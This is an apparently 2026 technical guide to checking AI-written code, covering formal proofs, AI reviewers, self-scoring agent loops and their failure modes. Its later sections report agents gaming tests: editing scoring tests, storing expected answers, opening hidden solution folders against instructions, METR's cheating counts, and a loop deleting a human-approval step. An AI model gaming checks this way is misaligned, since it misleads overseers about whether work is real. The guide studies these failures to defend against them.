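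For the online shop, the property could be that, for every order and every sequence of refund requests, the total refunded never exceeds the amount paid. A person would read the formal version of that statement instead of the payment code. But code that never refunds anything or pays the wrong customer can also have this property. One way to test a property is to replace the function with a deliberately useless one. If an agent can still prove the property for the useless function, the property is too weak.

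Even specialists often get properties wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents based on three different models to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications in Lean. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications. An agent could correctly prove that its code meets one of these 80 specifications and still have written the wrong program.

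In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips, where the proof shows that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

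Anyone relying on that proof needs to know that it doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other programs that use the library. The test programs could also give wrong answers without crashing.

Cost has been the main obstacle to wider use of proofs. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, and in May *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) described verified code as still too expensive for most production software. Proofs for 123 libraries suggest that the cost is falling quickly, but they are not directly comparable with seL4 because avoiding memory errors up to a size limit is a much smaller goal than showing that a whole kernel meets its specification.

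A proof also depends on the proven code matching the program that runs. Slides from Lean (2026) describe work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, in which a tool translates the engineers' Rust code into Lean. If the tool translated a function wrongly, the proof would apply to a different program. For SampCert, which Amazon uses to protect privacy in shared data, a custom tool works in the other direction, turning the proven Lean code into the program that Amazon runs, so SampCert's users have to trust that tool.

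A proof checker can greatly reduce how much of a mathematical proof people need to read. A small team at Anthropic started dozens of Claude agents, which wrote a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform they used. A reader needs to check only the theorem's statement and its definitions.

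### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can find faults that nobody thought to test for. In the Bun port, one reviewer noticed that the code used a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code had compiled and looked plausible. The reviewer had seen only the diff, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

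An empty report is weaker evidence than a passing test because it doesn't show what the reviewer checked. To know how far to trust such reports, a team needs the reviewer's catch rate, the share of real faults it finds. Sumner gives examples of faults his reviewers caught but doesn't say how many they missed or how often they raised false alarms.

A team can estimate both rates by testing the reviewer on old changes, including some that later caused incidents, and on planted faults. The results will probably overstate the reviewer's accuracy somewhat, because planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones and a model may have seen public fixes in its training.

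An AI reviewer's false alarms can use up much of the human attention it was meant to save. If 40 of 1,000 changes contain a fault, and the AI reviewer catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the sound changes, people will have 128 flagged changes to check, 96 of which are sound.

| | Faulty changes | Sound changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 864 | 872 |

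Only a quarter of the flagged changes are faulty. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the team spends eight hours on them. Catching 32 faults may be worth that time, but someone who sees three false alarms for every real fault may start to dismiss alarms out of habit, as people do with approval prompts.

Vendors also often report the share of comments that developers act on, but this is a poor substitute for the catch rate. A reviewer that made a few obvious comments and missed every serious fault could still get a perfect score. In a process like Bun's, where another agent applies the reviewers' suggestions, a high score would be even weaker evidence that the reviewers catch serious faults.

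Whether a comment is a false alarm can depend on what the team wants. In Sumner's June pull request, CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, pointed out a reversed condition that made Bun reject some valid font settings. The agents had copied the condition from the Zig version on purpose, and a note beside it already identified it as a probable bug. The comment would be useful to a team that wants correct behaviour but a false alarm to one that only wants a faithful translation.

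### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are independent, they both miss 20% × 20%, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, they still miss 20% together. For two reviewers who each miss a share m, the general formula is

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

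Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation | Faults missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

When reviewers tend to miss the same faults, their agreement can make a review look more complete than it is. Suppose there are 100 faults and two reviewers each find 80. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, they have 72 faults in common and find 88 together. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 80 × 80/72, or about 89. The team would conclude that about one fault remains, when 12 do. This method assumes the reviewers are independent, so a team should instead test them together on known faults.

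AI reviewers may miss the same faults because they use the same model or lack the same information. For example, the reviewers in *The Specification as Quality Gate* kept missing the same bugs when they didn't have the domain rules, so running them again would have added nothing. Giving a reviewer a fresh context, as Sumner did, keeps the writer's reasoning from influencing it, but doesn't supply a missing requirement or change what the model learned in training. Two Claude reviewers had checked every translated line in Bun, and the faulty assertion still got through.

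Reviewing code with a different model may help, but checking it with a different method is probably better. A compiler, a property-based test and a language model are less likely to miss the same fault because they work so differently. Meta's RADAR already combines methods this way.

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. This is the arrangement in which the writer and reviewer are most likely to share mistakes. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about this. Kerner (2026) reports the results for the technology news site VentureBeat.

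In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers at their organisations still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, although 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail. Some 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This check removes false alarms but can't find faults the AI reviewer missed. To find those, a team has to record the faults that reach users, and only 22% said their organisations do so.

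### Which checks are enough

The table is a starting point for choosing checks. The choices are judgements based on this evidence, and they assume the team can undo the change quickly, except in rows about lasting harm.

| Kind of change | Sufficient checks | What a person still reads |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and styling | Automatic checks, screenshots before and after, an AI reviewer | A small random sample |
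| Removal of unused code | Compiler, full test suite, a search for remaining uses | A small random sample |
| Refactoring | The old tests, unchanged, and a comparison of both versions on recorded inputs | Any difference in behaviour |
| Translation of a working program | The existing tests on the release build, comparison with the old program, AI reviewers, a gradual release | The translation rules, samples of the code, unfinished work and all differences |
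| Calculations with clear rules | Example tests from someone who knows the rules, and property-based tests | The expected answers and the stated properties |
| Code that reads files from strangers | Fuzzing, and a proof of memory safety where affordable | The proven property and its limits |
| New feature that is easy to switch off | Held-out acceptance tests and an AI reviewer that has the requirements | The acceptance criteria, and the feature itself in use |
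| Payments, permissions and stored data | All relevant tests, an AI reviewer based on a different model, and proofs of the most important properties | The properties and the risky code, because these checks don't yet replace a reader |

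## Building a loop of scoring, research and implementation agents

When a check can run without a human, agents can also use its result to choose their next change. This cycle of proposing, building and scoring work is a self-evaluating loop. For example, if a script can time a program, agents can try one idea after another overnight, keeping the changes that make it faster and discarding the rest. A person sets the goal, the scoring method and the limits beforehand, and afterwards reviews only the changes the agents kept.

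### The three roles

The research agent decides what to try, the implementation agent makes the change, and the scoring agent measures the result. The scoring agent can be an ordinary program if a command can produce the score, but it needs to be a language model if the score depends on judgement, such as whether a page is easy to use.

| | Research agent | Implementation agent | Scoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
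| Input | The goal, the rules and the record of earlier experiments | One experiment description and a copy of the code | The changed copy and the criteria |
| Output | A description of the next experiment | Changed code and a note of what it did | A score, and a pass or fail for each constraint |
| May change | Its own notes | Listed files in its copy | Nothing except its own results |
| May not see | Held-out results | Held-out tests | The implementer's arguments for its work |
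| Memory | The whole record | The current experiment only | The criteria and some graded examples |

The harness uses a fixed rule to decide whether to keep a change, rather than leaving the decision to any of the three agents. It also counts the time and money spent.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose experiments, strictly separated the research and implementation roles. The Researcher could not run experiments or read the code behind them. The Coder had to report an experiment as failed if the Researcher's description lacked important details, and could not suggest what to try next. Two other models checked every description and report for violations. The Coder saved its code and reasoning in an audit folder that the Researcher could not open.

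They needed these rules to measure the Researcher's choices separately from coding skill. A team that only wants good results can let one agent do both research and implementation, but should keep the scoring separate.

The record prevents the research agent from repeating failed ideas, so it should include every attempt. GitHub Next's *Autoloop*, a research prototype, keeps its history and lessons in plain text files on a separate branch of the repository. A person can read or edit these files and steer the work by commenting on the task. The implementation agent doesn't need this history. Starting it afresh for each experiment makes a wrong assumption from one attempt less likely to affect the next.

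### The loop in pseudocode

```
best = current version of the program
best_score = scorer.measure(best)
misses = 0

while time and money remain:
    record = read_log()
    idea = research_agent.propose(goal, rules, record)

    if the rules forbid the idea:
        add idea to questions_for_person
        log(idea, "set aside")
        continue with the next idea

    copy = isolated_copy(best)
    implementation_agent.build(idea, copy)
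    result = scorer.measure(copy)

    if the scorer itself failed:
        call_person() and exit

    if result meets every constraint
       and beats best_score by the required margin:
        best, best_score = copy, result
        misses = 0
        decision = "keep"
    else:
        discard(copy)
        misses = misses + 1
        decision = "revert"

    log(idea, change, result, decision)
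    if goal reached or misses == limit: leave the loop

run the held-out check on best
write the report, including questions_for_person
```

The isolated copy should have no access to live data or passwords, so a bad experiment wastes only the time it took. The required margin keeps the loop from accepting differences that are probably noise.

A constraint is a condition the change must not break, while the score ranks the changes that meet every constraint. Merging the two into one number lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. For example, if correctness and speed each count for half the score, a much faster program that gives some wrong answers could rank above a correct one.

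The loop alerts a person immediately only if the scorer fails, because all later results would be meaningless. It can leave ideas that break the rules for someone to review in the morning.

### Keeping the score out of the implementer's reach

An agent that can edit the scoring tests can raise the score without improving the program. It may do so in good faith, for instance by changing a failing test that it believes is out of date. If a speed test uses 200,000 orders and the agent cuts that to 2,000, the program may appear a hundred times faster.

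Telling agents to leave the tests alone is weak protection, since they often ignore instructions. The harness can instead transfer only the permitted files from the agent's copy to a clean copy of the project and run its own tests there, so any edits to the tests have no effect.

Only a person should change how the score is calculated, and only between runs. Agents can use the log to suggest changes. Scores from before and after a change aren't comparable, so the harness should then start a new record and remeasure the baseline.

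Even a protected score covers only what it measures. Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (2026) describes a loop that improved coding agents' instructions for moving a project's prompts into the company's product. The loop tested the instructions on six small projects, and the score rose from 0.35 to 0.824 over 14 experiments.

The biggest gain came from deleting a step in which the agent showed the user its plan and waited for approval. Nobody was there to approve plans during the tests, so the agent never started the work. The loop also deleted advice on two features that none of the test projects used. Langfuse kept some of the changes, such as an instruction to list every prompt before editing any code, and discarded the rest. If the tests had included a simulated user who approved sensible plans, there would have been no reason to delete the approval step.

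### Autoresearch: one file, one number, five minutes

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a very small loop of this kind with three main files. It gives an agent the code for training a small language model and lets the agent experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026).

| File | Contents | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|
| prepare.py | Data preparation and the evaluation | Nobody |
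| train.py | The model and its training procedure | The agent |
| program.md | Instructions for the agent | A person |

The agent edits the training file, trains a model for five minutes and reads a single number, validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it didn't train on. Lower is better, so the agent keeps the change if the number falls. One agent does both the research and the implementation, while fixed code does the scoring.

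The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. It also makes experiments comparable, because a bigger model has to make up for its extra computation within the same time. Karpathy acknowledges, however, that results from different machines aren't comparable. A commenter on the forum Hacker News also warned that a change may help in the first five minutes but limit how good the model eventually gets.

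Karpathy's instructions suggest running the agent with all permission checks disabled, so only the written rules seem to protect the evaluation file. That may be acceptable for a hobby project on a dedicated machine, but a company should make the file read-only or run it elsewhere.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that an agent Karpathy left running for two days carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a model with a depth of 12, and the larger one had a depth of 24. Training the larger model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took 1.80 hours instead of 2.02.

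Only about one experiment in 35 succeeded, and if the 20 gains were equal, each cut training time by less than 0.6%. Few people would spend a day looking for a gain that small. The result on the larger model is the best evidence that the improvements were real, because the agent had not tuned its changes on that model.

Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older set of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that his agent can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. But he also wrote on Hacker News that the agent seems to default to something like tuning settings without more specific instructions.

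For a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in another project that speeds up training. It then added new parts to the model, some of which helped, and training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a sentence from a person can change the kinds of ideas the agent tries.

### When to stop

Autoresearch has no rule for when to stop. Its instructions, which Verdent quotes, forbid the agent from asking whether it should continue, because "the human might be asleep". Langfuse added a rule to stop after five experiments in a row without improvement.

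Whether five is enough depends on how often experiments succeed. If each has a chance q of success, the probability of k failures in a row is

(1 − q)^k

At Karpathy's success rate of one in 35, the chance of five failures in a row is 87%, so Langfuse's rule would probably have ended his run almost immediately. To be reasonably sure that the rate had fallen below one in 35, he would have had to wait for about 103 failures in a row, which have a 5% chance at that rate. If one experiment in four succeeds, the chance of eight failures in a row is only 10%, so stopping after eight makes sense.

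These figures hold only if the success rate stays constant, but the easiest gains usually come first. A team should therefore also set a limit on time and money.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Many goals can't be reduced to one number from a script. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a harness that builds whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. A planner decides what to build, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator scores it. The planner does part of the research agent's job, but only once, at the start. After that, the evaluator's feedback goes straight to the generator.

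The first version worked like this:

1. The planner expands the request into a specification. It leaves out detailed technical instructions, because a mistake there would spread through everything built on it.
2. The generator picks the next feature and proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until they agree on a "contract".
3. The generator builds the feature. Each such round is a sprint.
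4. The evaluator opens the application in a web browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the server and the database.
5. The evaluator grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a hard threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

A hard threshold for each criterion prevents good looks from making up for a broken feature. An application that scores 9 out of 10 on three criteria and 3 on functionality averages 7.5, but it still fails if every criterion requires at least 6.

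The contracts were detailed. For a program that lets users make simple video games, the third sprint's contract had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. But because the generator helps set the criteria for its own test, it could propose ones that are easy to meet. The evaluator's review reduces that risk, and a person could reduce it further by reading the contracts for the most important features.

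The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to a single agent and to the harness. The single agent's application looked plausible, but its games didn't work because the characters didn't respond to the player's input. The harness planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced games that worked, although one character overlapped a platform and a wall blocked the way. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

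There was only one run of each, and the person who designed the harness judged them, so the comparison can't show which part of the harness made the difference. For the same money, the engineer could also have started 20 single agents and picked the best one, which might have come closer to the harness's result.

### Correcting an evaluator that is too lenient

Anthropic separated the evaluator from the generator because agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test gives a definite answer, but agents sometimes showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results too.

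A separate evaluator is still a language model and tends to judge other models' work generously. According to Anthropic, though, making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious cases.

The engineer corrected this by reading the evaluator's logs, finding judgements he or she disagreed with, and rewriting its instructions to deal with them. The grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds, and the evaluator still missed small layout problems and faults in features that it hadn't explored thoroughly. For visual design, the engineer also gave it examples of work with detailed scores.

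A team can make this calibration more systematic. Suppose a person tests 30 finished features without seeing the evaluator's grades and fails 12 of them. The evaluator failed only 5 of those 12, plus one that the person passed. The evaluator is therefore mainly too lenient, and the team can use the seven failures it missed to decide what to add to its instructions. The next comparison should use 30 different features, because the new instructions may work only on the original ones.

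The wording of the criteria also affects what the generator makes. In the design experiments, both agents saw phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality", and the designs started to look alike. Scores generally rose with each version, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. For work that depends on taste, the harness should therefore save every version and let a person choose.

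### What newer models made unnecessary

Each part of a harness compensates for something the model does badly, so a better model can make that part unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it estimated that its context was nearly full. An earlier harness handled this by repeatedly starting a fresh session with a handoff file. The tendency was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so the engineer removed the restarts.

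After the game maker test, the engineer tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, which came out during this work, the sprints were unnecessary, and the evaluator could grade the application at the end of the build instead of after each sprint. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator built an application with fewer features.

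The engineer tested the simpler harness by asking it to build a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The evaluator then found that users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline. In a second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

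These were central features, so the final check was clearly useful. Anthropic found that the evaluator had become unnecessary for simpler work, which Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone. The evaluator also couldn't hear, so its feedback on the music was less useful. Today's models are several versions newer, and a team that adopts one should again test removing one part at a time.

### How well agents choose experiments

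In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can direct experiments as well as people. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and at least two of them attempted each of eight AI research tasks. Experts and models directed the same Coder and had the same budget of 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers then compared each model with the best human attempt on each task, using

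compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours

The researchers counted the hours the expert and the model each needed to reach the worse of their two final scores. If the expert took the full 40 hours to reach that score and the model took 17.4, the multiplier is 2.3. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be small. The figure is also partly indirect, because the researchers compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and converted the result.

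The gain was mostly in speed. By the end of the budget, Opus 5.5 had improved on a simple starting solution by only 14% more than the best experts. But a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Once people have defined the problem, the score and the limits, they probably add little by choosing each experiment. But TasteVal left out several things that people still have to do or check.

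The benchmark supplied the problems, so it doesn't show whether a model can pick one worth solving. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark offers a little evidence on this. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers agree with its preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, but with so few pairs that is barely distinguishable from guessing. TASTE also measures researchers' preferences, and researchers may not prefer the proposals that would work best.

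TasteVal also gave every Researcher a clean, quick score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score. Even so, a person's time is probably better spent finding a good score than suggesting experiments.

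Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a change in score was real or just noise. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The harness can handle this for the agent by measuring each change several times and requiring a minimum gain.

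None of the 540 final submissions the researchers classified contained a newly invented component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the cause is more likely the tasks or the budget than a gap between people and models. TasteVal also ran one experiment at a time, while a company may run hundreds at once.

In another test, Opus 4.8 did the jobs of both Researcher and Coder. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The single agent cost about half as much ($101 a run against $190). A small team can therefore start with one agent for research and implementation, as Karpathy did, and put its effort into the scorer.

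### Making a slow program faster overnight

Speeding up a program suits a loop because a script can time it and existing tests can show whether it still works. A developer at the e-commerce company Shopify first asked an agent to speed up a 19.1-second build in one attempt, and the result didn't build. A loop then made the build 65% faster, partly by finding that one step processed 580 files when only 105 needed it. The developer rejected some of the loop's ideas, such as deleting many of the files.

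Willison (2026) describes a second case, in which Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a loop on Liquid, the company's template software. About 120 experiments led to 93 saved changes and a 53% speed-up on the benchmark. A script ran the tests and the timing together, and Willison thinks the work would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 unit tests. Lütke thought the result was probably somewhat overfitted to the benchmark.

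Suppose the online shop's nightly export, which writes all sales to a file for the accountants, takes two minutes. The developer writes the following brief (all figures in this example are invented).

| Part | For the sales export |
|---|---|
| Score | Median time of five runs on 200,000 recorded orders, on a machine that does nothing else |
| Constraints | All tests pass; the output is identical for 50 recorded days; memory use rises by no more than 10% |
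| Files the agent may change | The export directory, without its tests |
| Keep a change if | It meets every constraint and is at least 3% faster than the best version so far |
| Budget | Eight hours and $80 |
| Stop when | The export takes under 30 seconds, or eight experiments in a row bring no gain |
| Call a person if | The scorer fails |
| Held-out check | Orders from a different month, used once at the end |

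Requiring identical output would catch a shortcut such as leaving out some of the orders. At the start, scoring takes ten minutes per experiment (five runs of two minutes each). If the coding takes another five minutes, the loop can try 32 ideas in eight hours, and more as the export gets faster.

The first experiment fails. In the second, the agent notices that the program queries the database for customer details separately for each order, and replaces these queries with a single one for all customers. The time falls from 120 seconds to 66, every constraint holds, and the harness keeps the change. The loop stops after experiment 27, and the developer finds this report in the morning.

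| Morning report | |
|---|---|
| Result | The export takes 43 seconds instead of 120, a reduction of 64% |
| Held-out check | 49 seconds instead of 121 on another month's orders, with identical output |
| Changes kept | One request for all customers (120 to 66 seconds); tax rates read once (66 to 54); file written in larger blocks (54 to 47); a duplicate sort removed (47 to 43) |
| Changes discarded | 23: 14 brought too little gain, 6 broke a constraint and 3 crashed |
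| Side effects | Memory use rose by 7% |
| Reason for stopping | Eight experiments in a row without a gain, after 4 hours 10 minutes and $54 |
| Not tested | More than 200,000 orders, or two exports at the same time |
| To review | 118 changed lines in three files, starting with the customer request |
| Question for you | Do the accountants need cancelled orders? Leaving them out would save time but change the file |

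The harness should fill in the numbers from the log, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. The research agent only needs to describe the changes and write the question.

At the pace of the refund review, reading 118 lines takes about 16 minutes. Because each change is a separate commit, the developer can accept the first three and reject the fourth if saving four seconds isn't worth making the code harder to understand. The score didn't measure readability, so only the developer can make that choice. If the accountants don't need cancelled orders, the developer can update the expected output and start a new run with a new baseline.

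## Finding the faults that a self-scoring loop misses

A morning report like the one for the sales export can look just as good when the loop has achieved nothing useful. The gains may be measurement noise, or the new code may pass its tests without doing its job. The program may also have become harder to understand, or its users may no longer want what the score measures.

### Gains that are only noise

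Suppose the export loop tries 100 changes that have no effect. Timings vary a little from run to run, so some changes will look faster and others slower. If these timing errors follow a normal distribution, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. The table shows the effect when the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of an error, is 2%.

| Useless changes tried | Expected error of the best one | Apparent speed-up |
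|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations | 0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5% |

Under the brief for the export, the loop keeps any change that looks at least 3% faster. With this much noise, about 7 of the 100 useless changes would pass if the harness compared each with the same starting version.

Real experiments show the same pattern. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much researchers overstate a model's score when they train it with different random seeds, which change the score only by chance, and report the best result. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, the overstatement was 0.016 for the best of 10 seeds and 0.026 for the best of 100. The second error is 1.6 times the first, as the table predicts.

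Luck also inflates the gains from changes that do help. If real effects average zero and are normally distributed, then

expected real gain = measured gain × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the real effects, and e is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If s is 1% and e is 2%, a measured gain of 5% corresponds to a real gain of 1% on average.

A false gain usually shrinks or disappears when someone measures it again. The harness should therefore remeasure each promising change and ignore the original result, which luck tends to inflate. Averaging four fresh measurements halves the standard deviation from 2% to 1%. If a change must again look at least 3% faster to pass, a useless change has about a 0.1% chance of passing, and a change with a real gain of 4% has an 84% chance.

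If a change scores well only because it happens to suit the 200,000 recorded orders, it will score well on them every time, so repeat runs won't expose the problem. Testing the change on held-out orders from another month can.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how large this error can get. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions made the reported gain accurate on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The experiments didn't include coding tasks.

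Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for keeping a change, but these did not improve the final results. Some rejected real improvements along with false ones. One rule split the questions in half and used the second half to confirm the winner, which left fewer questions for each decision. A held-out check is mainly useful for estimating how much of a gain is real. It stops working if the team uses it to choose the best of ten runs, because the winner's held-out score then includes luck too.

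Guarding against this failure takes very little human time. Someone may spend ten minutes deciding how often to repeat each measurement, then a minute per run comparing the loop's score with the held-out score.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

A loop keeps whatever passes its tests, including code that works only for the cases those tests cover. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this visible-test overfitting and describes an agent that added a special case to a date library because of the settings in a visible test.

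Suppose the online shop's tests separately cover discounts, orders in dollars and single-item refunds. An agent can write separate code for each and pass every test, but the program may still refund the wrong amount for one item from a discounted order in dollars.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its commands worked separately but not together.

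Deliberate tricks were rare, but the search loop could favour them. In one run, an agent built a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop instead selected a later version that only stored the expected answers to the visible tests. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

SpecBench counts the whole gap between visible and hidden results as gaming, which is too broad. Even the genuine compiler had a gap of ten points, and an unfinished program that doesn't game the tests will often do worse on harder ones. But the gap still shows how far a team can trust the visible score. It tended to be larger for bigger programs, and more search did not reliably close it. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database but increased it by 25 points for the compiler.

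Agents can also game a score by using answers they find by accident. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measures this by placing solutions and tests in a folder on the agent's computer. GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in about a third of tasks. A general warning against shortcuts reduced this to 16%, and an instruction not to open solutions or tests reduced it to zero. But Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often after the general warning, and still opened them in 16% of tasks when told not to read the folder.

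A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, so opening them without a warning was not clearly cheating. In one such case, Claude Opus 5 told the user what it had read. The rates also depend heavily on the situation. When Roth and colleagues gave four models tests that contradicted the instructions, the models gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks, but on another benchmark they gamed at most 2%.

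Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the length of task, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

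The clearest sign that an agent has gamed its tests is a score on the visible tests far above its score on the held-out ones. A sudden jump in the score is also suspicious, as is code that mentions test names or sample values. Keeping tests and answers out of the agent's reach prevents the simplest tricks. The held-out tests should combine features as real users do, for example by requesting a partial refund on a discounted foreign order. The agent should also be able to stop and report that the tests contradict the request, so that gaming them isn't the only way to finish.

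Writing those tests might take a person one or two hours per project. Reading the change behind each unusually large jump would take perhaps another fifteen minutes.

### Code that gets harder to understand

A change can achieve its intended gain and still leave the program worse. In *The Coming Loop* (June 2026), Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works on the coding harness Pi, argues that loops make this likely. He finds current models' code "too defensive, too complex, too local in its reasoning". When something fails, the models tend to add a defence at that spot instead of preventing the bad state from arising.

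Suppose an order without a currency crashes the invoice page. An agent makes the page assume euros. A week later the same order crashes the refund code, and the agent adds the same assumption there. Then the export fails, and the agent makes it skip such orders. Every test passes, but three parts of the program now handle a case that should never occur, and they handle it inconsistently. A better fix would be to make the database reject any order without a currency.

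Each defence makes the program look more robust, so a loop will keep it. Ronacher thinks that after many rounds nobody may understand the system without asking a model, and the team would then depend on access to such models. He admits he is judging partly by taste. He also thinks the problem has grown since autumn 2025, because agents now work for half an hour or more without anyone steering them.

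He is enthusiastic about loops for other work, including translating programs between languages, speeding them up, scanning for security holes and doing research. These jobs either transform existing code or produce results that nobody needs to maintain for long.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and works for the company that sells it, takes a much more favourable view. *The Coming Loop* opens with him saying he no longer prompts Claude himself: "My job is to write loops." The developer Peter Steinberger wrote in a widely shared post on June 7 that people should be "designing loops that prompt your agents". Both statements came before Ronacher's essay, and neither deals with decay. They show that experienced developers find loops productive, but not that the resulting code stays easy to understand.

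Software Mansion's *Designing Loops*, a guide that quotes Steinberger and cites Cherny, makes a more careful case for unattended loops. It recommends them where checking the result is easy and reliable, such as fixing a failed build or trying to make a program faster, and advises against them for open-ended features and changes to architecture. The guide still differs from Ronacher on lasting code that has a good test. An agent can easily verify that an order without a currency no longer crashes the invoice page, but the test does not show whether the invoice page is the right place for the fix.

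### What benchmarks show about decay

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs and repeatedly extend their own code as new requirements arrived. It measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten paths through them. Each function's complexity is its number of paths times the square root of its number of lines. If a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines (complexity 200) and five functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each (complexity 100 in total), its erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. The paper also measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long.

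Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 open-source projects over their histories. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but generally did not slow the decay. The table adds recent results from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, with each model at its highest listed effort setting.

| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |
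| Agents in the original study | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The newer models write much less redundant code but still put a lot of complexity into a few large functions. The comparison with open-source projects is rough because the benchmark programs are small and new. The leaderboard averages also don't show whether a model's code still gets worse as it grows.

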